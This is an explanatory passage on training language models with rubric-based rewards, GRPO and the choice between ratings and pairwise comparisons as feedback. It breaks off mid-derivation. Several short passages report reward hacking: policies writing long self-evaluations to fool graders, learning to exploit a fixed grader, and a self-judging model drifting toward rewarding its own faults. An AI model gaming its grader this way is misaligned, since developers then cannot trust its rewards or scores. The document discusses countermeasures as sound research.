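### The training loop

One round of training has five steps:

1. A person or a language model writes a rubric for the prompt, usually before training begins.
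2. The policy writes a group of responses to the prompt, from 4 to 32 in the experiments below.
3. A grader marks each response against the criteria.
4. The program combines the marks into one reward per response.
5. The program updates the policy, which then writes new responses.

The developer writes the rubric once but has to run the grader at every training step. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used 64 prompts per step and 32 responses per prompt, so each step needed 2,048 calls to the grader. These calls took most of the training time, even though the grader marked all the criteria for a response in one call. Each rubric had 5 to 10 criteria, so a separate call for each criterion would have raised the number to about 10,000 to 20,000 per step.

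*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports that separate marking took 70–80% of the time in each training step, with 4 responses per prompt and an average of 11 criteria. Using the policy as its own grader shortened the steps by up to 30%.

### Combining the marks

When a rubric includes negative weights, dividing by the positive weights only keeps the best possible score at 1. With $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ for its mark (1 if met, 0 if not), the reward is

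$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\, w_j>0} w_j}$$

The ice rubric has three criteria: correct (3 points), complete (2) and short (1). Suppose the developer adds a fourth, "gives a false cause", with a weight of −2. Response D is complete and short but blames trapped air bubbles, so it earns 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 point out of 6, and its reward falls from 0.50 to 0.17. The other three responses keep their scores.

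The developer could instead reword the criterion as "gives no false cause" and give it a weight of +2. The scores would then be 1.00 for A, 0.88 for B, 0.75 for C and 0.38 for D. Gunjal and colleagues chose this kind of positive wording for their weighted sum.

The grader and the program must interpret a met negative criterion the same way. *MetaRubric* (2026) instructs the grader to mark such a criterion as met when the undesirable behaviour is present. Two sample rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* use opposite conventions. Each has a criterion with weight −1, but a response meets the first by failing to mention the risks of a treatment and the second by avoiding a mistaken assumption about solubility. A program that applied the second weight literally would penalise a response for avoiding the mistake.

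A weighted sum also discards information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of marks can earn the same reward. A correct but long and incomplete explanation of floating ice would get 3 points out of 6, exactly like D, which is complete and short but wrong. They replace the sum with a model from the theory of examinations, in which the chance of meeting a criterion depends on the response's underlying quality $q$. In its usual form, this model is

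$$P(c_j = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(q - b_j)\big)$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ measures how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad ones. A network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward then depends on the quality $q$ implied by the whole pattern of marks.

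A simpler remedy is a veto. Wolfe describes Rubicon, a training system in which failing a critical criterion can cancel the points from all the others. With a veto on correctness, D would score 0.

Despite these problems, adding up separate marks has a statistical advantage. Bhattarai and colleagues consider a grader whose mark on each criterion has an independent random error with variance $\tau^2$. The error in the reward then has variance

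$$\text{Var}(r) = \tau^2\, \frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}$$

For the original ice rubric, this is $\tau^2 \times 14/36$, or 39% of the variance of a single mark. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent. A grader that accepts the air-bubble explanation will mark D correct every time, so D will get full marks, and more criteria about the explanation may repeat the error.

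### The group-relative update

Most of these experiments update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek. Like REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, it takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token of a response the same advantage, but it adds the clipped update from PPO. For responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

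$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The original rubric scores for the four ice responses have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.19. The table gives each response's advantage with and without a veto on correctness.

| Response | Rubric score | Advantage | Score with veto | Advantage with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | +1.34 | 1.00 | +0.99 |
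| B | 0.83 | +0.45 | 0.83 | +0.55 |
| C | 0.67 | −0.45 | 0.67 | +0.11 |
| D | 0.50 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.65 |

Without the veto, training makes both C and D less likely, which filtering cannot do. But this effect depends on the other responses in the group. Early in training, when most responses may be worse than C, the same correct answer would get a positive advantage. With the veto, D's score of zero lowers the group average to slightly below C's score.

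Training a model to avoid bad responses works best on recent mistakes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of DeepSeek's open models, explains that a policy learns most from its own mistakes, while bad responses that it has since become much less likely to write can mislead or destabilise training. DeepSeek therefore skips a response with a negative advantage if the policy has changed too much since the version that wrote it.

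Because GRPO subtracts the mean, a criterion that every response meets has no effect on the update. If all four explanations were short, each would gain one point for brevity, and those points would cancel out. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the scores' scale. The two wordings of the false-cause criterion gave different scores above but lead to identical advantages.

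The division exaggerates small differences when the scores are nearly equal. Suppose three responses score 0.50 and a fourth scores 0.67 because the grader considered it short. The fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, more than A got for a perfect answer, even though it differs from the others on only one minor criterion, which the grader may have marked wrongly. DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide, so this response gets +0.13 and A gets +0.25. Bhattarai and colleagues keep the division and warn that inconsistent marks do the most damage when a group's rewards are almost identical.

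### *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested rubric rewards in medicine and science. They assembled about 20,000 prompts in each field, most with a reference answer. Two OpenAI models wrote the rubrics with access to the reference answers, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. It wrote 16 responses per prompt, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, graded them.

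The team combined the criteria in two ways. In the first, the grader marked each criterion separately and the program computed a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In the second, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the response an overall rating from 1 to 10.

They compared these with three other rewards, using the same policy and grader:

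- a plain rating from 1 to 10, with no rubric
- a rating from 1 to 10 for how well the response compared with the reference answer
- a score on one generic rubric for all prompts, with criteria such as conciseness and factual accuracy

The overall rating guided by a rubric worked best. It beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. The generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it missed what each question required. The weighted sum also did worse than the overall rating, and Gunjal and colleagues call it easier to interpret but potentially brittle. Their best result therefore supports showing a grader explicit criteria more strongly than it supports adding up points.

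In a further experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the models except the first used GRPO.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating guided by physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
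| Rating guided by a model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Reinforcement learning itself cannot be the source of the gain, because the plain-rating baseline was also trained with it, using the same grader. The reference-answer baseline shows that a large part of the gain comes from giving the grader a reference answer. Turning that answer into criteria added another 4.2 points here, but the advantage was small in the main experiments.

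None of the baselines used a reward model fitted to comparisons, so the results do not show that rubric rewards beat RLHF. GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so training could have fitted the policy to this particular grader's preferences. The same is true of the models trained on GPT-4o mini's plain ratings, however, and the gain on GPQA-Diamond does not depend on a grader's opinion because the questions have fixed answers.

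Changing the details of the rubrics moved the HealthBench score by only a few percentage points. Using all the criteria gave a score of 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for the essential criteria alone. Leaving out the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls were too vague to help. Inconsistent wording, which appears in the sample rubrics, could be another reason. Small differences may also be noise, since rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers led to a score of 35.9% in the earlier comparison and 37.2% in this one.

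Rubrics also made smaller graders more useful, though unevenly. With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the policy scored 22.0% after training on plain ratings and 26.7% after training on rubric-guided ones. With a 14-billion-parameter grader from the same family, the scores were 24.9% and 25.0%.

### Where rubrics come from

Experts can write the rubrics, as clinicians did for HealthBench, which has about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. This takes a lot of specialist time, and in the experiment above the physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. According to Wolfe, Rubicon assembled about 10,000 rubrics from people and models and found that adding more brought only marginal gains unless they were selected carefully.

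Creating rubrics from reference answers takes less work if a dataset already includes the answers. A model converts each one into criteria, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. But someone has to produce a good answer first, and any errors in it can carry over into the rubric. A good response may also lose points for taking a different approach from the reference.

A model can write a rubric from the prompt alone, with no human work on individual prompts. Gunjal and colleagues tried this with six models and got HealthBench scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, below the 35.9% for rubrics based on references. Larger models did not reliably write better rubrics. Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters led to scores of 31.9%, 31.1% and 32.7%. The likely cause, according to Liu and colleagues, is that a model that hasn't seen both good and bad responses cannot tell which criteria separate them, so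 it may write criteria that are true but useless, such as that the response should be helpful.

Comparisons and rankings can supply the missing contrast. *MatrixReward* (2026) shows a model four answers in order of their scores and has it write three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 3. The model is told to use the differences between the answers but to keep the criteria applicable to other valid responses. For the ice question, the model might compare D with A and add a criterion about why ice has a low density.

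Like Rubric-ARM, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains the rubric writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding rubrics that score the report people preferred above the one they rejected. This requires collecting comparisons first, and avoiding that step is one of the main attractions of rubrics. But the trained writer can then produce rubrics for prompts that have no comparisons.

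Finally, rubrics can change during training in response to what the policy writes. Wolfe describes how this worked for DR Tulu, a model that searches the web and writes research reports:

1. Before training, a model with access to search writes an initial rubric for each prompt. Its criteria stay in use throughout.
2. At each step, a model reads the policy's latest group of reports and proposes new criteria, some for strengths that the rubric does not yet cover and some for undesirable habits.
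3. The program scores the group on every criterion and drops new criteria on which all the reports score the same.
4. It keeps the new criteria whose scores vary most across the group.

The last two steps suit GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses. They also keep the rubric useful as the policy improves, while a fixed rubric can become too easy. However, they require extra model calls at every training step and keep changing the standard, so a rising reward no longer proves that the reports are getting better. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the policy research each task and write the criteria for its own training.

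Changing rubrics can also counter attempts to exploit the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites models that added long evaluations of their own work to fool graders. Some developers add the same negative criteria to every rubric to penalize known tricks, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that someone has to write these too.

### Rubrics from documents

Bhattarai and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory used another source of reliable information, roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A language model with 120 billion parameters analysed each document's subject and reasoning, then wrote questions about the document, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. A final step added expected terms and instructions for checking each criterion.

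During training, the policy received only the question, while the grader also received the passage and the rubric. The grader could therefore check the policy's claims against a passage the policy couldn't copy from. The grader could also award part of a criterion's weight, which gave the policy credit for partial improvements.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned model. On new questions from the same collection, its average rubric score was 26.1% before training, 41.8% after SFT on question–answer pairs from the documents, and 71.7% after GRPO. The SFT version was not trained on the best-scoring responses, so the comparison does not show how GRPO would perform against filtered fine-tuning. The same grader provided both the training rewards and the test scores, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the policy could have learned to exploit it.

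Tests with fixed answers are better evidence here. None of them came from the training documents.

| Test | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main, science | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, harder science | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The gains were largest in science, the subject of the training questions. But the original model did no better than chance on GPQA, which has four options per question, so some of its improvement there may come from giving answers in the expected form rather than from better reasoning. The results also come from a single training run. The team didn't test the SFT version on these benchmarks, so it is unclear whether SFT on the same documents would have produced similar gains.

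### Rubric rewards in released models

Developers have adopted rubric rewards for models in public use, usually alongside verifiable rewards. To train DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek used rules to check the results of reasoning and agent tasks, and a language model to grade responses to general requests, with a separate rubric for each prompt. It trained the model on all these tasks in one stage of reinforcement learning, because training on them in sequence can make a model forget what it learned earlier. DeepSeek also used rubrics for some web-search tasks, to reward helpfulness as well as factual reliability.

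Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, based the reward on comparisons guided by rubrics rather than on a fixed sum of points. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), its Kimi K2 model compared pairs of its own responses to open-ended prompts, such as requests for creative writing. It used three kinds of rubric: core rubrics for the assistant's general values, prescriptive rubrics against reward hacking, and rubrics that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria were compulsory, but the model could vary the weight it gave the others.

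A model that judges itself could drift towards rewarding its own faults. To limit this, Moonshot kept training the judge on responses to problems with checkable answers, to keep its judgements accurate as the policy changed. The company also used rubrics to prepare data for SFT. A grader checked simulated examples of tool use against each task's rubric, and only the successful ones entered the training set.

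For the next version, Moonshot extended rubric-guided grading from conversation to agents that write code, search the web or create documents and other products. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes graders that supplement the rewards from mechanical checks by judging qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task so that the policy would not adapt too closely to any one of them. These models show that rubric rewards work at the scale of a commercial product, but their developers also changed many other parts of the training, so benchmark scores do not measure how much the rubrics contributed.

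## Are ratings or comparisons the better measure of quality?

Every method described so far depends on someone's judgment of a response, and errors in those judgments pass into the model. Supporters of comparisons rely on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 observation that people distinguish two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. If this holds for text, comparisons should separate responses that ratings leave tied, and annotators should recover the true order of quality faster by comparing responses than by rating them.

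Supporters of ratings reply that comparisons push annotators to pick a winner even when the difference is trivial, and don't record how much the difference matters. If they are right, style should sway comparisons more easily than it sways ratings, and ratings should be more useful when a developer has to weigh an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another.

These predictions are hard to test because ratings and comparisons each serve as a definition of quality. If a study treats comparisons as the truth, ratings will look like the flawed measure, and vice versa.

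### Two formats, two groups of annotators

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked ratings against comparisons in *Peering Through Preferences*. They had Alpaca-7B, an early open model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rated single responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, did the same for 500 pairs, with 13 workers giving ratings and 13 others making comparisons.

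The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons by declaring the higher-rated response the winner, or a tie if the ratings were equal. The result differed from the direct comparison in 59.4% of the pairs that people judged and 58% of those that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.)

| Outcome for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
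| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons favored opposite responses in only 14.2% of human-judged pairs, so most of the disagreements are pairs that were tied in one format but not the other. People's ratings produced ties in 40.8% of pairs and their comparisons in 30.9%, which fits the claim that comparisons separate close responses better.

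Ties don't fully explain the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. The two formats agreed on 40.6% of the human-judged pairs, while unrelated judgments would have agreed on about 33%, given how often each outcome occurred. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they agreed on 42%, compared with 38% by chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because even when everyone used comparisons, a fourth annotator matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side recorded a tie.

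Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate two responses side by side. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings implied a different order from ratings given separately, so seeing the other response may matter as much as the kind of label the annotator gives. However, the researchers did not measure how often two rounds of the same format would disagree, so it is unclear how much of the difference is noise.

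The annotators' explanations suggest that they noticed different things when comparing responses than when rating them. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question and listed many rules. Two of the three annotators who compared two responses to it preferred the second, and one of them found the first "kind of boring in comparison". Annotators who saw each response on its own checked it against the rules, and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2.

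### Why each format favoured its own model

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and annotators judged the chosen responses against those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

Whether ratings or comparisons made better training data depended on how people judged the responses. When people compared responses, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time, the choice of the model trained on ratings won 39.2%, and the choice of the model trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people rated responses, the ratings model improved on random choice by 5 points and the comparison model by 4.3.

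A likely explanation is that each reward model learned to give high scores to the qualities annotators notice when using its feedback format, and judges who use the same format notice the same qualities. The loss function is not the cause, because the pattern remained when the researchers converted the ratings to comparisons and trained a smaller reward model on each dataset with the same loss. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged by comparison, the model trained on direct comparisons won more often (47.3% against 45%). When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged by rating, the model trained on converted ratings won more often (46% against 42%).

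The human results slightly favour comparisons. The comparison model was 5.9 points ahead on one test and 0.7 behind on the other, and the 0.7-point gap is too small to mean much with 553 instructions. But a developer would have to decide which format to trust before using either test to choose between them.

### The same annotators using both formats

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset removes one of these problems because the same annotators gave both ratings and comparisons. They saw a prompt with two responses, gave each response the five HelpSteer2 ratings, and then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

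Ratings and comparisons agreed closely here. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. When annotators strongly preferred one response, its rating was 3 or 4 points higher in 93.4% of cases.

Comparisons still added detail, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Some of these preferences may be accidental, though, because the form did not allow ties. If three annotators had no real preference and each chose one response at random as "slightly better", all three would agree a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues also kept the three most similar judgments when they had more than three, which makes accidental agreement more likely.

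The team's agreement figures also need care, because removing the hardest cases from a dataset raises agreement in any format. Cohen's kappa was 0.878 for the final comparisons and 0.791 for the final helpfulness ratings, but it was only 0.489 for the raw comparisons. The team raised it by dropping the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement, and then the 22% of samples where the average preference was close to zero.

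Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on the two kinds of label, using the same prompts and responses, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
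| Model that states which response is better | 90.0 |

Regression and scaled Bradley–Terry performed about equally well. The 0.3-point difference between them on 2,985 prompts could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in the labels. Their best model was trained on ratings and then on comparisons, so the two datasets seem to contain partly different information.

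The near-tie doesn't settle how pure ratings compare with pure comparisons. The annotators saw both responses when they gave their ratings, and their comparisons recorded how much better the preferred response was, so each format had the other's main strength. RewardBench also tests only whether a model picks the better of two responses to one prompt, so it doesn't measure a regression model's ability to score responses to different prompts on one scale.

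Because of this ability, the team recommends regression models for filtering fine-tuning data, where a fixed cut-off is useful. One of their Bradley–Terry models gave rewards from −33.50 to 2.65, and no score in that range marks a response as good. For RLHF they recommend Bradley–Terry models, preferably ones that start from a regression model, and call regression a close second.

### Converting ratings into comparisons

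A team that already has ratings may want to convert them into comparisons so that it can use DPO or a Bradley–Terry loss, but the conversion loses information. In the ice example, the ratings were 7 for A, 5 for B and C, and 2 for D. The conversion drops the pair of B and C because they tie, and it records A's five-point lead over D in the same way as A's two-point lead over B. It also discards the overall level of the ratings, so four mediocre responses rated 4, 3, 3 and 1 would produce the same comparisons.

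The lost ties can be a large part of the data. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both responses the same rating in 57.4% of pairs, so Bansal and colleagues would have had to discard more than half of the pairs. A developer can preserve the size of the rating gaps by using them to weight the loss, but the ties are still lost.

Converting ratings into comparisons can also introduce errors that direct comparisons avoid, because some annotators are stricter than others. Suppose a strict annotator gives B a 4 and a lenient annotator gives C a 6. The conversion makes C the winner by two points, even if both annotators would choose B when shown the two side by side. Strictness cancels out only if the same person rates both responses. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that comparisons made from ratings were poor training data for Bradley–Terry models. They suspect that annotators who rate responses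 individually don't think about which one is better.

Converting ratings into comparisons is attractive because ratings cost less to collect. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and $600 for its comparisons, for which they showed it each pair of responses in both orders.

### Lawyers with rubrics

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ratings and comparisons on responses they had designed to differ in quality. They took 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. They then prompted Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. The model wrote 50 answers to each task at each level.

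Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
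| Judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the method put the three levels in exactly the intended order, and 0 means no relation. The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 is much larger than the gap in the second row because Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task before they calculated the correlation. Each task had about 17 comparisons of each pair of levels. If every comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time, which makes the pooled order nearly perfect. Pooling helps rubric scores much less because lawyers who apply the same criteria share the same blind spots, and adding more lawyers will not remove them.

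The first row applies to a team that can collect 17 judgments per pair, and the second to a team that collects only one. Comparisons did better than ratings in both rows, and with all eight language models that the researchers tried as graders.

### Constructed quality and supplied rubrics

The intended order comes from Claude's instructions, and nobody independently established that the "excellent" answers were better legal work. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs and the good one to the intermediate one in 67 of 100. But GPT-5.4 was also comparing answers, so its check could confirm only that the levels look different to a judge who compares them.

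Length was the most visible difference. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would have reproduced the intended order almost perfectly. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the lower-level answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the original lawyers judged 300 of these pairs again. The share of judgments favoring the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

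A simple model separates the two influences. Let $Q$ be the advantage of an excellent answer over an even chance that has nothing to do with length, and $L$ the advantage of being longer:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

The solution is $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage. With length balanced, lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the longer rewrites. Length may also be part of quality, since a thorough legal analysis covers more exceptions. The result still weakens the claim that comparisons captured subtle expertise that the rubrics missed.

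A separate problem is that the rubrics' criteria often give the same score to answers of different quality. Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics to check whether an answer did the job, and some were very short (one had only two criteria). When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on individual criteria, about three quarters of the results were ties. Two answers that cite the right statute get the same point for it, even if one analyses the statute better. A rubric with criteria for depth of analysis might have distinguished between the answers much better.

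Some rubric scores that contradicted the intended order may have been accurate. The rubrics deducted points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. When GPT-5.4 applied them, average positive points rose with the intended level, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. If the longer answers contained more errors, their low scores were accurate. GPT-5.4's average scores put the excellent level above the intermediate one on 37% of tasks with the deductions and 83% without them. Removing the deductions made little difference for the human scores.

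The lawyers never gave a plain overall rating, so *JudgmentBench* is evidence against adding up points on these rubrics, rather than against ratings in general. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an overall rating guided by a rubric also worked better than a weighted sum.

### Biases of model graders

Language models now make many of the judgments used in training, and in recent studies they show the weaknesses that supporters of ratings and supporters of comparisons attribute to each other's format. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) tested how easily style sways a grader. They recorded which of two responses each of four open models preferred, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the models compared the responses, and in 9% when they scored each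 one separately from 1 to 7.

A grader that gives nearly everything the same score would also rarely change its scores, so Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the scores could detect real faults. They used instructions whose formatting rules a program could check. The scores reliably ranked responses that followed the rules above those that broke them, even when the worse response sounded more assertive. Comparisons became much less accurate in that case. When both responses followed every rule, the models gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time but judged them tied in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

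The order in which two responses appear can also affect a comparison. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of how models judge the relevance of search results, found that swapping the order of two texts changed the verdict in roughly 24% to 45% of cases, depending on the model. Close pairs were most affected. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that this inconsistency is less harmful than it looks, because close pairs often matter least for recovering the overall ranking. In reinforcement learning, however, many pairs may be close, because one policy writes all the responses.

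Ratings have the opposite weakness of hiding differences between responses. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested whether models gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred. On a scale of 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did so in only 50.1% of pairs. This rises to 92.6% if ties count as correct, so the model gave both responses the same score in more than 40% of pairs.

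A finer score can recover some of the hidden differences. A language model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it writes one. Suppose it gives response B a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 6, and response C a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. It would most likely write 5 for both, but the averages are 5.4 and 4.6. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had models rate on a 100-point scale and averaged the ratings by probability in the same way. When comparing two responses, they also combined the probabilities from both orders of presentation. With a 70-billion-parameter grader, conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. The comparisons also had faults, such as cycles in which the grader preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

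Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how far the ranking of several AI systems depends on which model does the grading. The measure is

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the systems' true average scores and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance that arises because graders favour different systems. A value of 1 means that one grader is enough. Extra test questions can't raise the ceiling because they don't change a grader's tastes.

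For single-response scores on MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was 0.600 with a mixed panel of nine graders and 0.798 with only the six current ones. For comparisons it was 0.986, though this estimate rests on only 11 systems. The advantage of comparisons depends partly on how good the scoring method is. On a set of questions that Anand selected because they separated systems well, single-response scores from the six current graders reached 0.929. Replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, which include a wider scale and some reference answers, raised the MT-Bench ceiling for single-response scores from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material.

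Comparisons also raised the win rate of whichever system was shown first by 8.6 percentage points. Developers can cancel this effect by running every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons, but they can't remove a bias that all graders share. If every grading model favors assertive answers, the ranking will be wrong even though the ceiling is close to 1.

### Weighing one prompt against another

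In theory, ratings have the greatest advantage over comparisons when a developer has to choose between improvements on different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the other has slightly better style on the other two. The second model wins the comparisons two to one, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each style improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better.

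They prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer, because comparisons do not contain the information needed to weigh one improvement against another. The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one response is from how often it beats another, but that frequency reflects how obvious the difference is rather than how much it matters. Almost everyone would choose a text without a spelling mistake over the same text with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

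An ordinary rating scale only partly solves the problem, since a 5 is not worth five times as much as a 1. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 amounts from five annotators, who took only about 6% to 10% longer than when they just chose the better response. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. The test favored the first model because it had been trained on amounts, but the result shows that they were consistent enough to learn from. Because the annotators still saw two responses at once, the study supports recording how much a difference matters, but not rating responses in isolation.

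### How the results fit together

The studies look contradictory partly because they changed several things at once. Bansal and colleagues used different crowd workers for each format and showed the raters one response at a time, and the ratings and comparisons barely agreed. Wang and colleagues had the same annotators use both formats with both responses in view, then removed the contested cases, and the two formats gave nearly the same results. Some of the apparent difference between ratings and comparisons therefore comes from what the annotators saw and how careful they were. *JudgmentBench* added another cause, the quality of the rubric, which can make single-response scores look poor even when the annotators are experts.

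Comparisons are more sensitive than ratings to small differences of every kind. They can separate two briefs that both deserve a 5, but for the same reason they can reward a brief for being longer or sounding more confident. Whether this sensitivity helps depends on whether the small differences in a dataset are mostly real improvements or style.

An experiment could separate these causes by varying them independently. Annotators from one pool would see either one response or two, at random. They would give an overall rating, mark the responses on a rubric or, if they saw two, choose the better one, with or without recording how strongly they prefer it. Some would repeat the same task weeks later, to show how much disagreement is noise. Every format would get the same number of paid hours, because a faster format produces more judgments, which can make up for lower accuracy.

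A test of the two formats would need responses whose differences in quality are known independently of either one. Researchers could insert factual errors of varying seriousness into good answers and vary length and tone separately. They could then train a reward model on each dataset, train the same policy against each reward model, and count the errors in the policy's answers by checking every claim. If comparisons still did better with length balanced and annotation hours equal, Thurstone's observation would hold for this kind of work. If ratings given side by side did just as well, the benefit would come from seeing two responses, and developers could get it while keeping a common scale. The test should also include choices between a serious correction on one prompt and small improvements on several others, where plain comparisons can be expected to fail.

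## Does reinforcement learning add anything to fine-tuning on rated responses?

A team that can score responses can use the scores to select fine-tuning data or to reward the model in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning costs more, but in one special case the two methods make the same update on average. Working through that case shows where any advantage of reinforcement learning must come from.

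### When the two updates coincide

Suppose a grader gives every response a reward $r$ of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Reinforcement learning then maximises the pass rate $p$, the total probability the policy gives to passing responses. Its gradient is

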